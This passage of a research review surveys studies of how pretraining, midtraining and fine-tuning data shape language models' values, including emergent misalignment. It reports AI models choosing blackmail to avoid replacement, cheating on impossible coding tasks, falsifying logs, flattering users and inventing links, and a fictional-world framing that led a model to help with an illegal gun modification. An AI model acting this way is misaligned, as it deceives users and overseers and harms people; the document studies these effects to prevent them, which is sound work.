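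The four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so the correlation of 0.88 cannot show that models take their politics from their corpora. Falcon 2's stances would probably match Olmo 3's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also say that their result is not causal. A causal test would need corpora that differ more in their politics. Feng and colleagues built such corpora, but they used much smaller models and deliberately one-sided text.

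Their findings on topics matter more for anyone dividing a corpus. Random shards of Dolma 3 would all have roughly the same political lean. But the left-leaning documents were more often about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones were more often about markets, taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A developer who sorts documents by topic could therefore give two runs different political leanings without meaning to, though neither team tested this.

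### Documents about how AI systems behave

Web text contains many descriptions of AI, from science fiction to research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model trained on this text learns how an "AI assistant" is likely to behave, and it may behave that way when a developer prompts it to act as one. If the text mostly describes AI behaving badly, the model may behave badly as a result. Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay.

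Tice and colleagues tested this with their four runs, each of which produced a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The "unfiltered" run used ordinary web text, and the "filtered" run left out most text about AI. The other two used the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents describing AI systems that act either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

Language models wrote the synthetic documents from 2,671 of the 4,174 test scenarios, those based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these scenarios, they wrote roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. In the documents, the AI also gives its reasons for rejecting the alternative. The formats included news stories, research papers, lectures and film summaries. The remaining 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents,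 so they show whether the effect carries over to new situations.

The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The last column is for models that had been through identical SFT and DPO and were given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | After post-training, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
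| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| With misalignment documents | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| With alignment documents | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and the effect was just as clear on the held-out scenarios, so the trained model was not simply recalling the right answer to each question. The held-out scenarios are fairly similar to the others, however, since the same model wrote both sets in the same two-option format and they cover similar dangers. Adding good examples also worked better than removing text about AI.

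The evidence that the misalignment documents caused harm is much weaker. With two options, random guessing would score 50 per cent, so a rise from 45 to 51 per cent could mean that the model became more inclined to misbehave or only that it lost a slight preference for behaving well. The score did not rise on the held-out scenarios.

The filtered run is also hard to interpret. Tice and colleagues used a keyword list designed to catch nearly every negative portrayal of AI, even if it caught much else. They removed any document that contained a term like "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that paired a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, including articles on software, biology and the military, and one passage that is mostly an advertisement for a networking course. They replaced the removed text by repeating documents that had passed the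 filter. The 14-point difference between the filtered and unfiltered models may therefore be partly due to the removal of text other than negative portrayals of AI.

#### After post-training

Post-training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. With no system prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 35 per cent of the time, and the model with alignment documents did so 13 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent before post-training. Tice and colleagues think this is because their safety examples dealt with harmful requests and toxic language, whereas the test is about deception and seeking power. More relevant safety training might have closed the gap.

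OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model of similar size, was tested for comparison. With the same system prompt, it chose the misaligned option 8 per cent of the time, about as rarely as the model trained on alignment documents. Other training choices can evidently have as large an effect as training on those documents.

The oddest result came from the model with misalignment documents, whose misalignment rate fell from 51 to 21 per cent, leaving it better behaved than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early gives the model a clearer internal representation of it, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. That would fit Sam and colleagues' finding that a base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. But it would not explain why the misalignment rate had already fallen sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining,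 when the model was still seeing the same share of misalignment documents. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error that would account for this earlier drop. There was only one run of each kind, so it may be a quirk of that run.

#### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents later in training. Some runs included them only in midtraining, where they came to about 500 million tokens. Others included the same number of synthetic tokens in a short extra stage at the end, mixed half and half with ordinary text. Runs that included the documents throughout used about eleven times as many synthetic tokens.

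| Documents | When added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misalignment | Final stage only | 74% | 43% |
| Alignment | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Alignment | Final stage only | 1% | 9% |

The late runs are the best evidence in the study. They branched from the unfiltered model's pretraining run, so chance differences in pretraining cannot explain why they diverged. The models chose the misaligned option 6 per cent of the time after midtraining on 500 million tokens of good examples, and 67 per cent of the time after the same amount of bad examples. Unlike 51 per cent, 67 per cent is clearly above guessing. The late misalignment runs also stayed worse than the unfiltered model after post-training, as expected under the theory of self-fulfilling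 misalignment, which makes the fall in the run with documents throughout even more surprising.

Documents added late had more effect on the base models and required far less text, but the effect partly wore off. The run that saw alignment documents only at the end went from 1 to 9 per cent with the system prompt, and to 15 per cent without it. After post-training, neither early nor late addition of alignment documents had a clear advantage. According to *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the group behind this work is now moving away from full pretraining runs, because midtraining is sufficient and lets it build on larger open models.

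#### How specific the effect is

The documents had to be close to the test to work well. Tice and colleagues also tried two kinds of positive fiction in midtraining. One was classic novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes decisions. Plot and scenery may have diluted the stories too much, or a small model may not be able to generalize from a loyal companion in a novel to a decision about its own shutdown.

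Personality tests showed a similar pattern. The models hardly differed on the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness. Before post-training, the alignment documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. The documents also lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

All the study's error bars come from rewording the prompts, not from repeating the training. An earlier draft shows why this matters. In December 2025, Tice and colleagues reported that further fine-tuning on harmless coding and multiple-choice questions made post-trained models return to their misalignment rates from before post-training. They took this as evidence that alignment learned in pretraining goes deeper than alignment learned in post-training. When they repeated the test with much more data, the effect disappeared,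 and they wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the final version, models stay close to their post-trained misalignment rates through about 730 million tokens of this fine-tuning.

The draft also reported larger effects from less text. The model trained on misalignment documents made misaligned choices 61 per cent of the time and the one trained on alignment documents 4 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the unfiltered model. But the alignment model's training data had also been filtered, so part of its difference from the unfiltered model came from removing text. The final version separates filtering from adding alignment documents.

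### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI tried the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three runs that began from this pretrained model. The first trained on 230,000 of the documents in which an AI behaves well (about 340 million tokens), the second on 230,000 in which it behaves badly, and the third on none. All three then went through reasoning training, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not mask or amplify the documents' effect.

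The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' two-option questions, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three also chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The researchers then ran seven chat tests, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use, and behavior in a scenario where blackmail would save the model from replacement. Good and bad documents led to similar results on five of the seven. The run with good documents did better on blackmail, while the run with bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Surprisingly, both matched or beat the run with no documents on every test. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents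 made alignment more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the story behaved well or badly.

In agent tests, where the model could cheat on impossible coding tasks or secretly break rules, the three runs did not differ significantly on average. The run with good documents did best on two tests, including one about falsifying logs, and worst on another.

The two studies differ in almost every respect except the documents:

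| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens |
| Stage | Pretraining, midtraining or just after | Between pretraining and reasoning training |
| Mixed with other text | Yes | No |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
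| How the model answers | Directly | After reasoning |
| Tests | Two-option scenarios and personality questions | Two-option scenarios, chat and agent tasks |

The two results are compatible. Tice and colleagues showed that text about AI can change which action a small model picks when a question describes a situation much like those in the text. OpenAI's researchers found a weaker version of this effect in a larger model, and it did not carry over to more realistic behaviour. Tice and colleagues could not have tested for that, because their models were too weak to act as agents.

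It is unclear why the effect was weaker. The amount of text is probably not the main reason, since 340 million tokens is not far below the 500 million that worked well late in training, although the larger model may need more. Reasoning training, the missing safety examples and the size of the model are all possible explanations. Comparing results across tests is more informative because it involves the same three models. The effect shrank as the tests became less similar to the documents.

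The chat results suggest that a model trained on a shard full of stories about dishonest AI might learn to recognise dishonesty, or to recognise when it is being tested, rather than become dishonest itself. OpenAI's researchers did not control for the possibility that the model recognises when it is being tested.

### One specific value: compassion for animals

Text about AI behaviour competes with a developer's later efforts to make the model safe. Compassion for animals is a simpler case because ordinary post-training does little to encourage or discourage it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) uses it partly for this reason.

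Researchers took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, and trained one copy on nearly 3,000 synthetic documents. These documents read like institutional reports and present concern for animal welfare as part of good decision-making, without telling the reader to care about animals. The researchers trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. A language model scored each copy's answers to 26 questions about situations in which animals might be harmed.

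| Ordinary fine-tuning examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first. Most of it was gone after 2,500 examples, and after 5,000 the remaining difference was no longer significant.

The format may not explain the initial advantage. The first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from 0.19 million, because in question-and-answer training the model learns only from the answers, which were short. The test also partly measures how well a model answers questions. Ordinary instruction training alone raised the base Llama model's score from 10 per cent to between 17 and 20 per cent. The same effect may explain why the second copy's score rose during fine-tuning on data that never mentioned animals, though Brazilek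 and Tidmarsh suspect a difference in the structure of the two datasets.

Some of the effect lasted. Another experiment compared a model trained on the animal documents with one trained on documents about dense cities, produced in the same way. The model with the animal documents scored 55.7 per cent on the animal questions, against 44.8 for the other. It was also more compassionate towards people, whom its documents never mentioned, and this difference remained after instruction training. The test of compassion for people had only 15 questions, so it would be worth repeating with more.

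They also found that the score depended on which model wrote the documents. When three models wrote them from the same template, training on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's version gave a score of 46.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3 for Grok 4 Fast's. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, two shards with the same topic, length and message can still teach a value to different degrees, and labels for topic or viewpoint would not reveal the difference.

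Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents survived far more fine-tuning than this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the contrast, since they added their documents to a model that had already been through post-training, while Tice and colleagues began with base models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started from a base model in one experiment, and ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion there too. The amount of text may also contribute, since Tice and colleagues used about a hundred times as many tokens even in their late runs. The training method may matter as well, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and later training may undo such changes more easily.

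### When later training points the other way

In both of these studies, the later fine-tuning was neutral or nearly neutral on the value in question. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a little of the fine-tuning data conflicts with the earlier text. Their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters.

The experiment used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of midtraining documents describes clerks who follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews partly by who has had the least work and never mentions cost. Another set describes clerks who pick the cheapest crew. Each version of the model trained on 190 million tokens of one set, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Each then went through general instruction training, followed by training on 8,192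 examples of the task itself. In every example, the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which motive was right.

The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives conflict. The model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Both models had the same fine-tuning, so the difference came entirely from the text they were trained on before it.

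They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive, and repeated the fine-tuning. The first model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. The same sensitivity appeared in smaller models and with different amounts of midtraining text.

In conversation, the charter model barely changed. It still knew the rules and said about as often as before that it preferred following them to making a profit. A developer who asked the two fine-tuned versions about their values would have found almost no difference between them, even though one followed the charter nine times in ten and the other about one time in eight.

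Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too, even without conflicting examples. With a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 points when the researchers used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When they let the model reason, it often worked through ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. OpenAI's researchers saw something similar, which makes reasoning training a more plausible reason for their weak results.

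The text also did not reliably teach rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared only in the midtraining documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a control model trained on unrelated text. The figures for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were 37 and 26 per cent. The gains shrank when the documents described these two clauses without showing an AI applying them.

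Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, but an effect as large as the fall from 90 to 13 per cent is unlikely to be random variation between seeds. A more serious limitation is that the charter exists nowhere outside their documents. Values such as honesty appear throughout an ordinary corpus and in most post-training data, which may make them harder to dislodge. As Baines and colleagues note, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had better results with such values. They found in 2026 that documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its model should behave, improved behaviour in unfamiliar agent tests, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues tested public methods and expect that AI companies have more effective ones.

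## What a fine-tuning dataset teaches as a whole

In Baines and colleagues' trading experiment, 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were enough to overturn what the model had learned from earlier text. Ordinary fine-tuning datasets can also contain conflicts, and one may include thousands of answers that refuse a risky request and thousands that go along with one. What a model learns depends on how these examples combine, and therefore on which of them are in the same training run.

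In the simplest account, a model follows the average push of its training examples. Suppose 600 examples each push it one unit towards refusing and 400 each push it one unit away, for an average of +0.2. If the examples are split in half at random, each half also averages about +0.2. If they are sorted by direction before the split, the first half contains 500 examples that push towards refusing and averages +1. The second half contains the other 100 and the 400 that push away, so it averages −0.6.

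In symbols, let $u_i$ be the push from example $i$ and $v_a$ the direction that stands for value $a$. A dataset $D$ then has the average signal

$$m_a(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} u_i \cdot v_a,$$

and if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal halves of $D$,

$$m_a(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m_a(D_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m_a(D_2).$$

This ignores the fact that each example's push depends on the model's current weights, so it needs testing.

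### Olmo's values from one stage to the next

The most direct test is *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which studies Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The model's developer, the non-profit institute Ai2, publishes the data and checkpoints for every training stage. The study tested five checkpoints with 43,960 requests that set one value against another, a method from Zhang and colleagues, and fitted a ranking of 265 values to each checkpoint.

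The base model's ranking looked unsafe, as expected of a text predictor that simply continues a harmful request. SFT raised values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness", which the researchers attribute to the safety examples in Olmo's SFT data. DPO then moved such values back down and raised others, including "goal orientation", "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". The final model did not give safety much priority. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, changed the ranking least, perhaps because it rewarded only answers a program could check.

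"Safe" and "non-safe" are loose labels here, since luxury isn't dangerous. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a workshop paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels from the same project, also traces most of the change during DPO to a single habit, Olmo refusing less often.

### Predicting the change before training

The researchers then tried to predict these changes from the data alone. For each DPO pair, they ran both answers through the pre-DPO model and subtracted the rejected answer's internal activations from the chosen answer's to get $u_i$. SFT data has no rejected answer, so they subtracted the activations for the model's own answer to the same prompt instead. They built $v_a$ from the test's example answers for each value. For each of the 265 values, they averaged the projections of $u_i$ onto $v_a$ to get $m_a$, and predicted that the values with the highest $m_a$ would rise most.

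For Olmo's DPO stage, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. Most of the change was a drop in refusals, so the method may have mainly detected that drop. When refusals were excluded, the test still gave some signal, though many values still changed together.

The method predicts the order of changes in values but not their size. A positive $m_a$ does not mean that value $a$ will rise, because a value's direction can include a generic component that almost any dataset would match. The researchers also tried gradients and ordinary text embeddings in place of activations. Activations worked better for DPO, and embeddings worked better for SFT. Embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code whose text looked like harmless programming but which lowered some safety-related values.

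One per cent of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as the whole, which the statistics of averages help explain. Olmo's DPO set has about 260,000 pairs, so 1 per cent is 2,600. If the projections of single pairs have standard deviation $s$, the average of 2,600 random pairs will typically differ from the full set's average by only about $0.02s$. Large random shards of one dataset should therefore teach nearly the same thing, but a shard may change the model less than the full dataset does. Training on 16,000 of the DPO pairs changed Olmo's values less than training on all of them.

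### Training on half of the examples

The researchers also split datasets by the direction of their examples, into a "safer" half and a "less safe" half. Further SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made Olmo safer. Training on only the "safer" half made it safer still, with half as many examples. DPO on HH-Helpful, a preference dataset of human judgements about helpfulness, made Olmo less safe, and the "less safe" half alone made it even less safe.

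So training examples with opposing effects partly cancel within a run, and removing one set strengthens the effect of the other. This is the best evidence that two shards of one fine-tuning dataset can teach different values without any new data.

Training on the opposing halves produced weaker changes that were harder to predict. Averaging would explain a weak effect from a half whose examples nearly cancel, but the researchers think the strength and coherence of the examples also matter, and their method measures neither. Two runs on sorted halves may therefore not end up equally far on either side of a run on the full dataset.

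A dataset's effect also depends on the starting model. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 16,000 DPO pairs, the differences between the answers reversed direction but stayed the same size. Yet the swapped pairs, which favoured refusing, changed Olmo more than the originals did. Olmo had already learned to refuse during SFT, and strengthening that habit was easier than weakening it.

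DPO on HH-Harmless, a companion set of judgements about harmlessness, made Olmo *less* safe, even though the set's chosen answers are safer on average than its rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to even the chosen answers being much less safe than what Olmo would have written. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in a pair, so it doesn't directly stop a third, better answer from becoming less likely, and a shard that looks safe by itself can still make a model worse.

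These experiments sorted the examples by roughly the same tendency the researchers later measured. Developers more often divide data by topic, source or date. Those shards would differ less in their average signal, unless the topic, source or date happened to correlate with a value.

### One run for each value

Two other groups took existing preference data and made a separate dataset for each value. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, assembled 49 sets of 4,000 pairs with no pairs in common. In every pair, one answer expressed the set's value clearly more than the other. They trained a model on each set, repeated this with four base models, and tested every result on 66 values. If the model sided with a value in a fraction $a$ of conflicts before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

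$$G = \begin{cases} (a'-a)/(1-a) & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\ (a'-a)/a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A rise from 60 to 70 per cent closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so $G = 0.25$.

Each run usually strengthened its own value but also changed others. Similarity between the values' descriptions barely predicted the measured effects, with a correlation of only 0.05. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45, and the ceiling for any measure of this kind was about 0.89. A developer who names two shards "honesty" and "privacy" can therefore tell little from the names about how the runs will differ on other values.

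In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) made 15 such subsets and trained eight models on them. Training on positive values made the models safer, and training on any of the values, even the negative ones, made their language more human-like, validating and sycophantic. The subsets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, so differences between the runs partly reflect the amount of data. The labels were also uneven, with human annotators recognising violence in 99 per cent of the answers sampled from the violence subset, but empathy in only 38 per cent of those from the empathy subset.

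Both experiments used pairs selected for a clear contrast rather than simply dividing a dataset, and Arora and colleagues reversed any pair whose rejected answer expressed the value. The results show how far runs can diverge when the selection is deliberate.

### Leaving examples out

Removing the examples that display a behaviour often does not remove the behaviour. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo's midtrained model on 25,000 SFT examples and studied seven behaviours, including leaning liberal, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored every example for its likely contribution to each behaviour, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the model still produced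 such statements after the researchers removed 10 per cent of the data.

Refusal was the one behaviour that filtering reduced. In another run, Rosser and Lee trained a model on coding problems alone. Most of the seven behaviours still appeared, but refusals did not increase until the researchers added back the examples most associated with refusing.

Rosser and Lee suspect that midtraining had already taught the model an assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning brings out, and that SFT taught it to refuse. If so, SFT runs on different topics might produce models that share most of their manner and politics and differ mainly in what they refuse. That would also fit the Olmo halves, where the clearest changes were in safety. The study used small adapters and about 1 per cent of the full SFT set. When it started from a model that had not been through midtraining, the run on coding alone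 differed more from the run on everything, so the similarity between runs depends on the starting model, $\theta_0$.

Google DeepMind found that omitting examples is quite different from supplying contrary ones. Its researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts, with answers from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Olmo's own data. Gemini's answers taught the model to doubt that the year was really 2026. The researchers then changed only the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date:

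| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Doubt about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Appears |
| Olmo | Gemini | Disappears |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

Blackmail in a contrived test scenario showed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts. Other Gemini answers apparently contained enough of the trait to make up for the missing examples. If this holds more widely, moving all the examples of a bad habit to another shard would not reliably keep the first run from learning it, but a few hundred good answers to the same prompts might.

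### Does preference training change values?

DPO changed values a great deal in Olmo, but Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and, at regular intervals, asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

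SFT changed the models' stances early and strongly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral stance by 38 percentage points, most of it within the first tenth of the run. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 15 points. These shifts matched the data, where about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive, though neither dataset was designed to teach opinions.

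Preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then changed relatively little, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points, a larger shift than Alpaca produced on immigration. DPO's shifts on UltraFeedback were smaller, at most 13 points on the three topics with reported figures.

Bhatia and colleagues blame a small "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in length, tone or style rather than in the side they take. To test this, they generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as chosen, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. As with Olmo's swapped pairs, DPO strengthened an existing leaning more easily than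 it reversed one.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | *Value Drifts* | Olmo study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 and Qwen 3 | Olmo 3 |
| SFT data | WildChat or Alpaca | Olmo's own mixture, with safety examples |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF | Olmo's own set of about 260,000 pairs |
| Measure | Stances on 11 topics | Ranking of 265 values |

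The preference pairs are one likely reason. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Olmo's set combines GPT-judged pairs with pairs from Delta Learning, which contrasts a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's. In some of these pairs, one answer complies and the other refuses, so the two differ greatly in the values they express.

But the pairs cannot fully explain the difference. HH-Helpful and HH-Harmless are the two parts of HH-RLHF, which barely moved stances in one study and made Olmo less safe in the other. What each study measured probably matters more. A model can become more willing to help with dangerous requests without changing its views on immigration, and the Olmo ranking is especially sensitive to refusals. The SFT data may also matter, since a model with little safety training has less of it to lose.

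Evidence from Google DeepMind supports *Value Drifts*. The company compared production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT, and the two versions of each model scored similarly on tests of refusal, misalignment and cheating. It does not claim that this holds for other model families. The result is also compatible with Olmo's, because preference training may be able to change a model's values even if the later stage of Gemini's training preserved them.

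### A curated dataset that weakened refusals

The interpretability company Goodfire examined Olmo's preference set, Dolci, in detail. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally matches a recognisable concept. They grouped related features and measured how much more often each group $m$ appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones, giving a score $u_{i,m}$ for each pair $i$. Then they clustered the pairs by subject and compared each cluster $B_k$ with the rest:

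$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar{u}_m(B_k) - \bar{u}_m(\text{all other pairs}),$$

where $\bar{u}_m$ is the average score over the pairs in brackets. This is close to asking what a shard made of $B_k$ would teach that the other shards would not.

When the model answered prompts from Dolci, the predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in how features changed after DPO. Predictions about individual clusters, each containing a particular kind of prompt, explained 58 per cent. Many of these clusters held only about 0.1 per cent of the data, often too little to change the model visibly.

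The analysis found pairs that taught compliance with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one whose prompt is set in a fictional world without ethics, where the user wants help finding a dealer. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, a model that had refused to explain an illegal gun modification for a "thriller novel" tried to help. Refusals of harmful requests fell in Llama and Olmo models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, as did refusals of harmless requests. In its own account of the finding, Ai2 (2026) attributes part of the regression to these pairs.

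Other lessons were too narrow to show up in a dataset-wide average. Scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed, but the model began to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. It also added more links when people asked for help with sensitive problems, and nearly all of the links were invented. Putting the physics pairs in a separate shard could make that lesson much stronger in one run, and an overall sycophancy score might still not show it.

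Bhalla and colleagues compared several repairs. Filtering removes the offending pairs. Reward shaping keeps them but subtracts a penalty:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the original reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Filtering can at best stop the data from teaching something. Shaping can also push the other way, and it was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones. Neither method worked well on the local habits. Filtering out pairs of distasteful fan fiction, for instance, did not stop DPO from encouraging it, perhaps because the SFT data contained a much larger cluster of the same material.

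### Examples that carry over to distant tests

The average signal of a dataset does not show how widely the trained behaviour will generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional scenarios that tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The first training set contained similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. In the second, the AI's answers also discussed the ethics of the choice. The third contained ordinary conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

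| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in greater quantity | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did best on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on scenarios like the test, almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

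The advice's effectiveness depended largely on the last step of producing it, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 per cent, barely better than with no training, so the advice's distance from the test did not explain its effect. Two shards could contain the same prompts and recommend the same actions but have very different effects, because only one explains the reasons well.

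Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then on a small set of general conversations. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though none of the stories dealt with blackmail specifically. Tice and colleagues had much less success with rewritten novels. Anthropic's stories describe the AI's reasoning and emotional life in detail, and its models are more capable, so either difference could explain the better result.

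The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. The training tasks were meant to make the model more harmless, so they pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

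## Narrow harmful data: concentrated, spread out or diluted

Anthropic trained Claude on examples of advice about users' dilemmas, and this improved its behaviour in situations that looked nothing like those examples. Training on bad examples can have equally broad effects. If a split puts a small, consistent set of them in one shard, the model trained on that shard may learn bad behaviour that goes well beyond the habit they show.

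In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Most of the effect disappeared in a control version with nearly identical code, in which the user asked for flawed code for a security course. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the measured rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

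The effect isn't limited to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same result from bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice, and it is also harder to filter out.

But many models do not become misaligned when trained on narrow harmful data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were clearly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both of the seeds tested. Three others were more misaligned with one seed but not the other. The misalignment tended to appear late, after the model had mostly learned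 to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of that skill. A run that makes many passes over a small shard may therefore be at more risk than one that makes a single pass.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Nadaf gives two explanations. In the first, which he calls inference, the training examples are evidence about who wrote them. A model that has learned to imitate many kinds of author shifts towards the kind that would write such answers. This affects every topic because that kind of author would behave badly on all of them. The security-course version has little effect because a well-meaning teacher could have written it.

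In the second account, accumulation, the broad change in behaviour is a by-product of optimisation, and an author plays no part in it. Training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect other behaviour.

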